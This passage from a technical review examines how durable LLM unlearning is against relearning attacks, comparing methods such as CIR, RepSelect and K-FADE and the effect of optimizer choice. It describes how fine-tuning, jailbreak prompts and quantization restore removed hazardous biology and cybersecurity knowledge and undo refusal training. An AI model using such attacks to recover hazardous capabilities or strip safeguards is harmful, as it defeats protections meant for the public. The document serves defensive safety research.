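where $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. The proof by Xiao and colleagues asserts this dependence on variance without deriving it. Their simplification even points elsewhere. If the attacker minimizes the squared distance to the original representations, using $\kappa$ times the identity makes every direction recover at the same rate.

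The formula does follow from a model of one linear layer. Let $D$ be the part of the unlearning change that is still in the weights, and suppose that the attacker trains the layer to reproduce its original outputs. The error on an activation $a$ is $Da$, and the loss is half its average squared length. The gradient is $DA$, where $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ comes from the relearning data. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies $D$ by $I-\eta A$, and along a principal direction of the inputs

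$$D_T v_k = (1-\eta s_k^2)^T D_0 v_k \approx e^{-\eta s_k^2 T} D_0 v_k .$$

This is Theorem 2 with $c=\eta$. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives the step-by-step version for linear regression, and *Position* (2025) derives the continuous one. Learning is slower along directions in which the data hardly vary, because a wrong weight there causes only small errors, which produce small corrections.

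If $cT = 0.05$, a direction with a variance of 100 recovers $1-e^{-5}$, or 99%, of its original value. A direction with a variance of 1 recovers $1-e^{-0.05}$, or about 5%, and would need 100 times as many steps to recover as much. The dominant direction limits how far the learning rate can be raised, because with a variance of 100, gradient descent diverges once $\eta$ exceeds 0.02. At $\eta = 0.01$, a single step restores the dominant direction completely, while the minor direction recovers 1% of the remaining gap per step and needs about 460 steps to reach 99%.

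This model describes a layer's inputs, but the measured ratios describe outputs, so the measurements support it only indirectly. Xiao and colleagues also give a version for weights that uses K-FAC's curvature approximation to include the output side. In this version, a change that connects one input direction to one output direction decays at a rate of $\eta\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the variance of the inputs and $\beta$ the variance of the output gradients along those directions. An input direction with a variance of 100 can therefore be as slow to recover as one with a variance of 1, if the variance of the output gradients is a hundredth as large.

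### How much unlearning and relearning overlap

Sondej and colleagues measured where whole weight changes lie relative to a layer's inputs. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, they computed the leading principal components of the activations on hazardous biology text, then calculated how much of each change's squared size along these components fell in the top 50. The share was 33% to 41% for four ordinary unlearning methods, 34% for 50 steps of relearning, and about 6% for their own method, RepSelect.

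These are shares of only the analyzed part of each change, and they differ between models. In Qwen3.5 9B, the top 50 components held 50% to 62% for the ordinary methods and the attack, compared with about 4% for RepSelect. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3.2 3B, with 25% to 41% for the ordinary methods, 17% to 27% for the attack and about 11% for RepSelect. The Llama analysis covered 400 components, so a perfectly even change would have put 12.5% in the top 50. Two changes with similar shares can still point in different directions, because 50 components can be combined in many ways.

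All the ordinary methods used AdamW, so rescaling each weight's update separately did not prevent the concentration. RepSelect used plain stochastic gradient descent, so its low share comes from damping the dominant directions, not from a whitening optimizer.

Sondej and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a formula for the overlap. Let $G$ be the gradient on the forget set, with singular values $\sigma_i$. Suppose that unlearning completely avoids the top $k$ input directions of $G$ and that the attacker's total weight change is proportional to $G$. The share of the attacker's squared size that falls in the directions available to unlearning is then

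$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

If the singular values are 100, 10 and 1, avoiding the top direction leaves 1% of the attack in the other two, and avoiding the top two leaves 0.01% in the third.

The formula is exact, but its assumptions are strict. RepSelect damps the top directions but doesn't remove them. A long attack also won't stay proportional to one gradient, because the gradients of the dominant directions shrink as those directions recover, and further training acts increasingly on the minor ones.

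It follows as a corollary that a LoRA attack of rank $k$ or less has no overlap if its input directions all lie among the top $k$. Sondej and colleagues' measurements are evidence against this premise for $k=50$. In Llama 3.2 3B, a LoRA adapter trained on the forget set put only 13% to 16% of its analyzed squared size in the top 50 components, close to an even spread. The measurements do not show whether the premise holds for $k=512$, RepSelect's default.

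Another experiment in the paper tests the theory more directly by confining the unlearning update to one band of components at a time. Updates in lower-variance bands generally produced more unlearning before the attack, and the attack undid less of it. The exception was Qwen3.5 9B on text about animal abuse, where updates in higher-variance bands produced more unlearning at first but were less durable.

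### What follows for whitening

The effect of whitening is inferred from the linear-layer model rather than measured. Suppose a layer's inputs have variances of 100 and 1 along two directions. The raw unlearning gradient then has sizes of 10 and 1 along them, by the weight version of Theorem 1. Flattening makes the sizes equal, and a full inverse reverses their order. The table shows what remains after relearning with $cT=0.05$.

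| Update | Size in dominant and minor direction | Squared size left in the weights | Squared effect on the layer's output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10 and 1 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Flattened | 1 and 1 | 45% | 0.9% |
| Full inverse | 0.1 and 1 | 90% | 45% |

Flattening moves half of the weight change's squared size into the slow direction, where most of it survives. The full inverse moves nearly all of the squared size there. The last column is less encouraging for whitening, because a change in the slow direction has little effect on the layer's output. The data have only a small component along that direction, which is also why a change there is slow to reverse.

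Real layers have many more minor directions than dominant ones, which favors whitening. With 100 minor directions instead of one, the flattened update keeps 45% of its squared effect on the output, as long as the changes in all 100 contribute to unlearning and are not just noise.

A full-rank flattened update in a square layer changes every input direction equally, whether or not the gradient's singular directions match the principal components. Across the 400 components analyzed in Llama 3.2 3B, 12.5% of the change would fall in the top 50, close to RepSelect's 11%. The full inverse depends more on these directions matching, and Sondej and colleagues found only a 65% overlap between the top 50 directions of the gradient and those of the activations.

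*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less recovery after unlearning with SOAP than with AdamW. This inference would predict that result, but the paper suggests the reason is that SOAP shifts the model's representations more.

There is also an argument for doing the opposite of whitening. Many unlearning methods add a gradient for the forget set to one for the retain set. If these are 10 and −9.5 along some direction, the sum is only 0.5, and any step along that direction helps one goal and hurts the other. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the combined gradient's weak singular directions, which whitening would amplify. The paper analyzes the tradeoff between forgetting and retention, not durability. But under a fixed disruption budget, amplifying these conflicts could cancel out any gain from whitening.

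### The attacker's optimizer and data

How quickly minor directions recover depends on the attacker's optimizer. They recover slowly under plain gradient descent, but if the attacker multiplies the gradient by $A^{-1}$, each step changes $D$ to $(1-\eta)D$, and all directions recover at the same rate.

Whether it is slow also depends on the attacker's data, since $A$ comes from the texts the attacker trains on. Xiao and colleagues' attack trains on 80% of the forget set and tests on the other 20%, so the two sets have similar statistics by design. If a more specialized dataset raised the variance of the minor direction from 1 to 100, recovery along that direction in the earlier example would rise from 5% to 99%.

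The opposite case is an attacker who has only unrelated text. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that each weight's gradient contains the activation of its input, so training on unrelated text barely moves weights whose inputs are active only on forgotten content. This protection weakens once the attacker has forget data, they add, but even then the location of the changes made by unlearning was informative about how much knowledge relearning recovered. They scored 30 unlearned models by how much unlearning had changed weights important for the forget set while sparing those important for the retain set. The rank correlation between this score and the recovered knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for overall distance from the original weights. However, the score mainly separates pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that change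 all the weights slightly. It ranks these methods only coarsely, and a comparison of Adam with Muon would fall in this group.

Xiao and colleagues offer a further reason for durability that doesn't depend on speed. They suggest that minor directions hold details of individual texts. Unlearning uses the held-out facts, but the attacker trains on other facts, whose gradients along these directions average out. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common. The ratio of signal to noise in a batch of $B$ texts is then about

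$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}} .$$

With 32 texts, the ratio is 17 for $\rho=0.9$ and 0.57 for $\rho=0.01$. The researchers conclude that no amount of training on related data can reliably restore the minor directions. This conclusion is too strong unless $\rho$ is exactly zero, because averaging over 100 independent batches would raise the ratio for $\rho=0.01$ to 5.7.

This argument doesn't apply well to refusal training. A forgotten fact may be missing from the attacker's data, but compliance is a general behavior that an attacker can teach with almost any set of harmful requests. The argument from speed could still apply, though the evidence for overlap is weaker for refusal training. Ponkshe and colleagues found that later fine-tuning used the leading directions of an alignment change about as much as random ones. Because they ranked directions by the size of the weight change rather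 than the variance of activations, their result doesn't contradict RepSelect's, but it provides no evidence that the same pattern holds for refusals.

### Large changes and other routes back

The linearized model also requires small weight changes. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that such a model often describes fine-tuning with prompts on small datasets. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the linearized model's error when regularization keeps the weights near their starting point. An attacker has no reason to regularize, and unlearning may already have changed the weights a lot. In Xiao and colleagues' main cybersecurity experiment, gradient ascent raised the error on ordinary text by 50% before the attack began. A linear model also cannot capture the curvature effects that Springer and colleagues describe, which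 can bend later training toward directions it avoids at first.

A behavior may return through changes to other weights even if most of the original weight change survives. Suppose that a hazardous text produces an input of 10 along a dominant direction and 1 along a minor one, and that the model gives the hazardous answer when a weighted sum of the two is high enough. Unlearning lowers the minor weight by 1, so the sum falls by 1. Gradient descent on that text can restore the sum by raising the dominant weight by 0.099 and the minor weight by 0.0099. The model then gives the answer again, although 99% of the reduction in the minor weight remains. In the linear-layer model, this does not happen on average, because principal components are uncorrelated across the whole dataset, but it can happen with a small relearning set or a change in another layer.

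In the cybersecurity experiment, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 25.1%, and relearning raised it back to 57.0%. Any change that remained in the minor directions did almost nothing to prevent the model from recovering the knowledge. But gradient ascent changes those directions very little, so the result does not show whether a larger change there would withstand relearning.

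## Experiments: preconditioning the gradient factors during unlearning

If relearning is slow along minor directions, an unlearning method should last longer when its changes lie there. Three recent methods control where the change lands by preconditioning. Each computes an ordinary gradient $G$ for a layer and changes the weights by a multiple of

$$P_{\text{out}}\,G\,P_{\text{in}},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ acts on the input directions and $P_{\text{out}}$ on the output directions. K-FAC and Shampoo have the same form. CIR uses matrices that delete dominant directions, RepSelect uses matrices that shrink them, and K-FADE uses inverse curvature. None of the experiments below uses Muon, Shampoo or SOAP, but one of RepSelect's ablations (runs that change one part of a method at a time) applies an update close to Muon's.

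### CIR: deleting the common directions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the gradient for making a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris with the gradient for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. The cosine similarity was 84%. Most of what the layer represents at that point concerns capitals and sentence structure rather than France, so an unlearning step on one fact also damages the other. An attacker who then trains the model on other capitals repairs the shared part, which also restores the model's ability to recall that Paris is the capital of France.

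The experiments compared two ways of protecting the other facts, both using the capital of Italy as a guide to what an edit should leave alone. With individual weights blocked, the damage to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the forgetting of the French one. With whole rows and columns of the weight matrix blocked, it was only 5% as large. The damage follows rows and columns because each token's gradient is an outer product. For the same reason, rescaling weights one at a time, as Adam does, is an imprecise way to separate two facts.

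CIR applies the same idea to directions that don't line up with rows and columns:

1. Pass through the forget set and record the activations entering each feed-forward matrix and the output gradients coming back.
2. Compute the mean and the leading principal components of each.
3. On the next pass, remove from every activation its part along the mean and the top 24 components, and from every output gradient its part along the mean and the top 36.
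4. Form the weight update from what remains, and recompute the components after each pass.

Suppose an activation and an output gradient each measure 10 along a common direction and 1 along a rare one. The ordinary update then has an entry of 100 that links the two common directions and an entry of 1 that links the two rare ones. CIR keeps only the entry that links the rare directions.

The researchers paired this filter with a new objective, MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward block away from its original value. On Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped CIR once the error on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, but allowed two older methods a 3% rise. After a relearning attack, accuracy on hazardous biology had dropped 80 times as much with CIR as with the best older method, and accuracy on cybersecurity 30 times as much. These ratios are large mostly because the older method's drops were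 tiny. Its drop on biology was at most 1.25 points, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100.

That comparison also mixes the effects of the filter and the new objective. A cleaner comparison tests an older objective, Circuit Breakers, with and without the filter on five ranges of layers. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the attack was 55% to 57% without the filter and 44% to 53% with it. Also changing the objective to MLP Breaking lowered the best result from 44% to 37%. The filter therefore helps by itself, but the objective matters about as much.

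Sondej and Yang also connect durability to disruption. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, they recorded the accuracy when the error on retain data had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack never raised accuracy above the recorded level, so the forgetting achieved before the threshold lasted through the attack. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this held, so the exact figure is fitted to these runs.

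### Targeting minor components in the objective

Xiao and colleagues combine CIR with their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which changes the objective, not the gradient. MCU removes the mean and the leading principal components from a layer's output before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss depends only on the minor components. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous cybersecurity questions. The original model answered 57.6% correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

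| Method | WikiText error, relative to original | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 1.105 | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 1.005 | 26.2% | 28.5% |

CIR lowers the accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, while MCU alone lowers it by only 3.8. One possible reason is that CIR filters both the input activation and the output gradient, while MCU only steers the output gradient toward minor directions. MCU's update still multiplies that gradient by the full input activation, which the common directions dominate.

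The researchers chose a separate stopping threshold for each method, so the runs disrupted the model by different amounts. This puts CIR at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it disrupted the model far less than MLP Breaking alone, yet its unlearning still lasted longer. The benefit depends on the objective, however. With RMU in place of MLP Breaking, CIR lowered the accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 50.5%.

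Two controls support the focus on dominant directions. In the first, the researchers removed the same number of directions from the middle of the spectrum, or at random, instead of the top ones. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. In the second, they compared checkpoints with equal forgetting, and MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%.

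The gain from MCU is less certain than that from CIR. The tests were small, with about 41 questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biology. On biology, removing eight directions gave 26.4% after relearning and removing four gave 24.3%, but removing two gave 36.7%, which is worse than CIR without MCU. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) nudges the weights in an unfavorable direction before computing each gradient and does not target minor components. It did better than MCU on cybersecurity but worse on the other two datasets.

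### RepSelect: shrinking instead of deleting

RepSelect, the later method by Sondej and colleagues, makes a single weight update:

1. Train a small LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model readily produces the unwanted text.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradients over the whole forget set without changing the weights. Then discard the adapter.
3. For each feed-forward matrix, compute the top 512 singular directions of the summed gradient, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{512}$.
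4. Multiply the part of the gradient along the $i$-th input direction by $\sigma_{512}/\sigma_i$, then do the same for the output directions.
5. Apply the result once, at a strength that fits the disruption budget.

The strongest directions shrink almost to nothing, the 512th stays as it was, and so does everything weaker.

The experiments compared RepSelect with five established methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using five forget sets: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about famous people, answers that encourage animal abuse, and sycophantic answers. Every method had 30 tuning trials, the usual disruption budget of 0.01, and the same ten-pass relearning attack. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers after the attack more than the best baseline did. Its reduction was 4 to 40 times as large,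 with a median of 10.

These figures average each method's ten best trials, chosen by the same score that is reported. At the median trial, most baselines barely unlearned anything while RepSelect kept most of its advantage, so the selection doesn't explain the gap. On biology, Sondej and colleagues also measured how much the model's free-form answers overlapped with the correct answers after the attack. The overlap fell from 28% to 17% with RepSelect, compared with 25% for the best baseline.

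RepSelect has two advantages: it removes more knowledge within the budget, and relearning restores a smaller share of what it removed. On the biology dataset, the original Llama model gave correct answers a per-token probability of 16.0%. NPO, a baseline that treats the forget set as dispreferred answers, lowered this to 13.7%, and RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%. After the relearning attack, the probability rose to 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, which undid about half of NPO's reduction and 13% of RepSelect's. If the attack had undone only 13% of NPO's reduction, NPO would have ended at 14.0%, still far above 3.8%. Most of the gap on this dataset therefore comes from how much each method can make the model forget within the budget.

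Loosening the budget to 0.3, thirty times the standard limit, still left every baseline above 11% after the attack. RepSelect reached 0.5%, but at that limit its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 71% to 49%.

### Flat and inverted updates

Some of RepSelect's ablations amount to a comparison between whitening and the full inverse. Let $G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ be the forget-set gradient, and let $k$ be the number of damped directions. Damping one side multiplies the $i$-th singular value by $\sigma_k/\sigma_i$, and damping the other side multiplies it by the same factor again. For $i \le k$, the singular values become

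$$\sigma_i\cdot\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_i} = \sigma_k \quad\text{(one side)}, \qquad \sigma_i\cdot\Big(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2 = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_i} \quad\text{(both sides)}.$$

Damping one side makes the top $k$ singular values equal, which is what Muon does to them apart from the overall scale. Damping both sides inverts them, as the full inverse in the theory section does. Sondej and colleagues point out that when damping is based on the forget set, it doesn't matter which side one damps, and damping one side by the squared singular values gives the same update as damping both sides by the singular values.

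Muon still differs from one-sided damping in that it enlarges the weak directions, which RepSelect leaves unchanged. For example, a layer might have 4,096 directions and a gradient with singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with $k$ = 512.

| Update | Stable rank | Share of squared size in top 50 directions | Share beyond the top 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.6 | 99% | 0.1% |
| One side damped | 960 | 5% | 47% |
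| Both sides damped | 619 | 0.03% | 72% |
| Muon (exact flattening) | 4,096 | 1.2% | 88% |

The inverted update has a lower stable rank than the flat one but puts far less into the dominant directions. Muon's share in those directions falls between the two because it enlarges the many weak directions. Whether this helps depends on how much of the weak directions is noise, and RepSelect leaves them unchanged because of that noise.

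For the ablations, the researchers switched off the adapter and searched for the strength at which each variant just used up the budget. Without damping, gradient ascent failed to unlearn within the budget. Damping one side with forget-set directions worked better, and damping both sides consistently worked better than damping one. In terms of spectra, the flat update worked better than the raw one, and the inverted update worked best.

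This is the closest available evidence on how an update like Muon's would compare with an equally disruptive raw or inverted one, and it only partly favors whitening. Flattening the gradient gives some of the benefit, but suppressing the dominant directions further gives more. However, RepSelect flattens one gradient summed over the entire forget set and takes one step, while Muon flattens the gradient of every batch, with some momentum, and adds up many steps, whose total need not be flat. Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs unlearned more before the attack but held up worse after it, so later steps seem to be less durable than the first ones.

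Two results suggest that the weaker directions contain more than noise. Damping more directions improved durability up to 128 directions and changed little between 128 and 1,024. When the update was confined to one band of directions, as described in the previous section, even the band beyond the first 1,024 produced lasting forgetting.

### Why a fixed budget favors the inverted update

A preconditioned method can take larger steps within the same disruption budget. This is partly how the method works, though it looks like a confound. Suppose the forget gradient is 10 along a dominant direction and 1 along a minor one, and the curvature on ordinary text is 100 and 1, respectively. Suppose also that each kind of update is scaled until the second-order estimate of its divergence on ordinary text reaches 0.01.

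| Update | Change along dominant and minor direction | Forgetting before the attack | Forgetting from the minor direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.014 and 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.0014 |
| Flattened | 0.014 and 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| Full inverse | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The three updates disrupt the model equally and cause similar amounts of forgetting at first. If relearning then restores the dominant direction and leaves the minor one unchanged, the last column shows how much forgetting remains, which is about 70 times as much for the full inverse as for the raw gradient. The full inverse can make a larger change along the minor direction without disrupting the model more, because changes in that direction have little effect on ordinary text.

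If all three had moved the weights equally far, the ratios in the last column would be about 1 to 7 to 10 instead of 1 to 10 to 70. A comparison between Adam and Muon therefore needs to state what it holds equal, because comparing them at equal disruption measures an optimizer's practical value, while comparing them at equal distance isolates the effect of direction.

### Which text supplies the statistics

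RepSelect's main experiments compute the directions to damp from the forget set itself. Sondej and colleagues argue that the top directions are not specific to hazardous text, but their variance figures only partly support this. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top ten directions hold 19% of the variance of the hazardous biology text and 4.5% of the variance of ordinary biology text. For directions 300 to 400, the shares are 5.0% and 3.6%. The gap between hazardous and ordinary text is therefore larger in the top directions than in the later ones.

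The argument for damping the top directions is that ordinary biology text varies more along them in absolute terms. It varies about 13 times as much along each of the top ten as along each of directions 300 to 400, so a change along a top direction does more harm to the model's performance on that text. A method that measured this harm directly would damp a direction only to the extent that ordinary text varies along it.

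In the ablations, the better source of directions depended on the strength of the damping. With strong damping, where the researchers divided by squared singular values on both sides, directions from the retain set worked better than directions from the forget set on famous people, sycophancy and animal abuse for all three models. For Qwen on famous people, the probability after the attack was 24% with the retain set and 38% with the forget set. On the two hazardous-knowledge datasets, the two sources gave results within 0.8 percentage points of each other. With the weaker damping of the main experiments, the forget set tended to be the better source.

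Sondej and colleagues now recommend the squared version with retain-set statistics. They justify it as an approximate K-FAC step, because the squared singular values of the retain gradient roughly match the variances in K-FAC's two factors. No whitening optimizer can reproduce this step from the forget gradient alone, because the step also depends on ordinary text.

### K-FADE: the full inverse with retain-set curvature

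McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, take the natural-gradient step itself. Their method, K-FADE, splits the forget set into a few parts and handles one part per step:

1. Fit K-FAC's factors $A$ and $H$ on the retain set, at the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient $G$ of a score that rises as the forget text becomes less likely.
3. Multiply by both inverses to get $R = H^{-1} G A^{-1}$, with a little damping for stability.
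4. Update the weights:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\,\frac{R}{\sqrt{\langle G, R\rangle}} .$$

Here $\langle G, R\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries across all trained layers. Dividing by its square root gives every step the same disruption budget, an estimated divergence of $\alpha^2/2$ on the retain set, however large the gradient is.

The researchers often use EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that keeps its directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. In the five-token example of the theory section, this would remove K-FAC's error.

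On the chat model Zephyr 7B, eight such steps lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64% to 30% and on cybersecurity from 45% to 28%. Two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, lowered accuracy about as much. K-FADE stayed closer to the original model on 30,000 general instructions, with an average divergence of 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. General knowledge scores were close, at 57.2% for K-FADE, 57.5% for RMU and 56.7% for ELM.

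A second experiment tested whether K-FADE can imitate a model that never saw the forget set. It used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and an unlearning method then tries to remove the facts about some of them. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and one trained without those authors, so values near 1 are good. When the forget set covered a tenth of the authors, one K-FADE step reached 0.85, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. K-FADE also scored slightly higher on retained knowledge.

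McKinney and colleagues then compared curvature approximations on a smaller model. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave a much better tradeoff between forgetting and disruption than a diagonal approximation, which treats each weight separately. The diagonal version eventually produced as much forgetting but considerably damaged the model's other abilities. This supports the view that directions matter more than individual weights, although the diagonal version used a full inverse, while Adam uses an inverse square root.

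### Why K-FADE's unlearning does not last

K-FADE uses the full inverse but mostly doesn't resist relearning, so the full inverse isn't enough for durability. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on one of three datasets: WikiText, harmless papers on virology and biology, or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all of the accuracy on hazardous biology returned. K-FADE resisted training on WikiText better than RMU and ELM did, but it didn't withstand training on the virology and biology papers. McKinney and colleagues conclude that it doesn't protect open-weight models.

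A likely explanation is that they measured the curvature on the retain set, which for the biology steps was WikiText alone. Suppose that general virology vocabulary produces a variance of 0.1 along some direction in WikiText and 100 in virology papers. K-FADE makes a large change along this direction because the change barely affects the loss on WikiText. An attacker who trains on virology papers then reverses the change quickly, because the same direction dominates in those papers. In the linear-layer model of the previous section, recovery depends on the variance in the attacker's data, not in the text that the developers wanted to protect.

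Two observations fit this account. K-FADE held up best against training on WikiText, the text used to estimate its curvature. When asked how a virus enters a cell, the unlearned model produced gibberish, so the edit had damaged its general knowledge of virology as well as the hazardous details. RepSelect takes its directions from the hazardous texts themselves or, in the recommended variant, from a matched retain set such as ordinary biology text, and either choice would damp a direction that all virology text shares. After unlearning with RepSelect, further training on ordinary biology text raised the model's answer probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

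The two studies also differ in the model, the objective, the attack and the measure, so comparing them can't test the explanation. Refitting K-FADE's curvature on biology text and repeating the attack would settle whether it is right. If it is, a minor direction is worth using only when it is also minor in the attacker's data.

K-FADE's update has another use when the developer keeps control of the weights. McKinney and colleagues saved the difference between the unlearned and original weights and added it to fine-tuned models:

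$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

This lowered accuracy on hazardous biology again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked better than adding the saved updates from RMU or ELM. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API could do this cheaply after every job, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to do it.

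### Stochastic gradient descent against AdamW

Plain stochastic gradient descent alone probably doesn't explain RepSelect's advantage over its baselines, which used AdamW. The ablation without damping also used a plain gradient step, and it failed within the same budget. The objective is an unlikely cause too, because Sondej and colleagues also ran RepSelect over several passes using NPO's loss with the damping, and the results were about as good as with a single step.

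The evidence for damping is therefore stronger than the headline comparison suggests, but we can't use it to rank the optimizers, because the researchers did not run RepSelect's objective with AdamW or Muon, or any baseline with plain gradient descent. They did test SAM with NPO's loss on Llama and biology, where the answer probability after the attack was 15.6%, slightly worse than with NPO alone.

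### From facts to tendencies and refusal

CIR assumes that whatever is common across the forget set is irrelevant to what the model should forget. This assumption is reasonable for facts, because each involves its own rare details. Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deception, where the harmful representation may itself be common.

RepSelect's datasets on sycophancy and animal abuse test this worry. The method beat the baselines on both, and ten examples of animal abuse were enough to produce more than half of its full effect on that dataset. Removing the adapter reduced the gain by 14% to 66% on tendencies and famous people, but did not reduce it on hazardous knowledge (biology and cybersecurity). Sondej and colleagues explain that models usually suppress harmful tendencies, so the gradient points to the right target only after something has brought the behavior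 out.

The animal abuse experiments also separate durability from the amount of forgetting better than the biology experiments do. On Llama, NPO and RepSelect started relearning with nearly the same per-token probability for the harmful answers, 12.4% and 12.8%, compared with 15.6% in the original model. Relearning then erased almost all of the baselines' gains, often within one pass, while RepSelect kept an advantage.

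That advantage was small. After the attack, RepSelect's probability was 17.8%, higher than in the original model before any attack. On Qwen it was 18.3%, compared with 12.8% in the original. Sondej and colleagues report that the probability per token was 13% lower than in an equally attacked original model. They add that this compounds, making a given 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. But a model that is much less likely to repeat a reference answer word for word can still produce another harmful one, so this measure is weak evidence of how often the attacked model would comply.

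Refusal training is a harder case than unlearning for CIR and for damping based on the training set. Unlearning pushes the model away from many different harmful texts that share mostly language and topic. Refusal training trains the model toward similar answers, so the dominant direction of the output gradients is the one that produces the refusal, and CIR would delete it.

Retain-set statistics avoid this in principle, because they damp a direction according to how much it occurs in ordinary text rather than in the safety data. A refusal direction that is rare in ordinary answers would then survive. Retain statistics did better in the ablations on sycophancy and animal abuse, which is consistent with this, but those ablations also concern unlearning. A direct test would be to train a model on refusals with each kind of damping and count how often it complies after the attack.

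## Experiments: changing the optimizer and keeping the objective

CIR, RepSelect and K-FADE use updates designed specifically for unlearning. A developer choosing between Adam and Muon would more likely keep an existing objective and swap the optimizer. Several unlearning experiments do this, with optimizers that use more or less information than Adam. None of the experiments below uses Muon or Shampoo, but they show other differences between optimizers that a reader could mistake for an effect of spreading.

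### Second-order unlearning

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, started from influence unlearning, which estimates in one step what the weights would have been without the forget set:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_f(\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the training error and $\nabla \ell_f$ the gradient of the error on the forget set. One step is inaccurate for a large model, so Jia and colleagues took many small ones with Sophia, a second-order optimizer. Sophia keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $h$, of its squared entries, which serves as an estimate of the curvature's diagonal. Its update is

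$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(\gamma h,\, \epsilon)},\, 1\right),$$

where clipping limits each entry to between −1 and 1. Like Adam, Sophia treats each weight separately, but it divides by $h$ instead of its square root.

The curvature may hardly have mattered in practice. Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.04 and $\epsilon$ to 0.00001. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001, $\gamma h$ is far below $\epsilon$, so the ratio is 100, which clipping reduces to 1. With a gradient of 0.1, the ratio is 250 and is also clipped to 1. The curvature term would change the step only for steady gradients above 25. At these settings, Sophia is close to a method that keeps only the gradient's sign, except when gradients are very small.

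The benefit of Sophia depended on the objective. On the TOFU benchmark, the original model answered 85% of the questions about the authors it was supposed to forget. With GradDiff, an objective that raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, accuracy fell to 73% with AdamW and 10% with Sophia. With NPO, accuracy fell to 16% for both optimizers. Jia and colleagues tuned the retain set's weight separately for each optimizer. For GradDiff, it was 0.3 with AdamW and 2 with Sophia, so the two runs did not minimize exactly the same objective.

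In a small test, jailbreak prompts raised accuracy after NPO from 16% to 25% with AdamW and to 20% with Sophia, a difference of 20 questions out of 400 between the two optimizers. Jailbreaks leave the weights unchanged, so this is weak evidence about relearning. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test robustness comprehensively.

### Ranking optimizers by grade

An experiment from October 2025 directly tested how the choice of optimizer affects the robustness of unlearning. The researchers ranked optimizers by "grade", or how much information they use. Second-order methods use curvature, first-order methods use gradients, and zeroth-order methods use only values of the loss. Compressing the gradient to fewer bits also lowers the grade. The researchers concluded that lower-grade optimizers often produce more robust unlearning.

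The first test was 4-bit quantization, which shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. If unlearning moved a weight only slightly, the weight often rounds to the same level it would have without unlearning, so quantization can bring back forgotten text. With NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting Harry Potter books or BBC news articles, unlearning with Sophia survived quantization worst, and Adam was second worst. Two compressed versions of Adam, 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam, did better. 1-bit Adam keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient.

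The researchers suggest that training with coarse gradients makes a model tolerate coarse weights. A simpler possibility is that 1-bit Adam moves the weights further. In the theory section's example, where a gradient has a steady part of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, Adam's average step is 0.11. With the usual momentum of 0.9, 1-bit Adam's average step is 0.37, more than three times as large at the same learning rate. The researchers searched the same range of learning rates for both optimizers.

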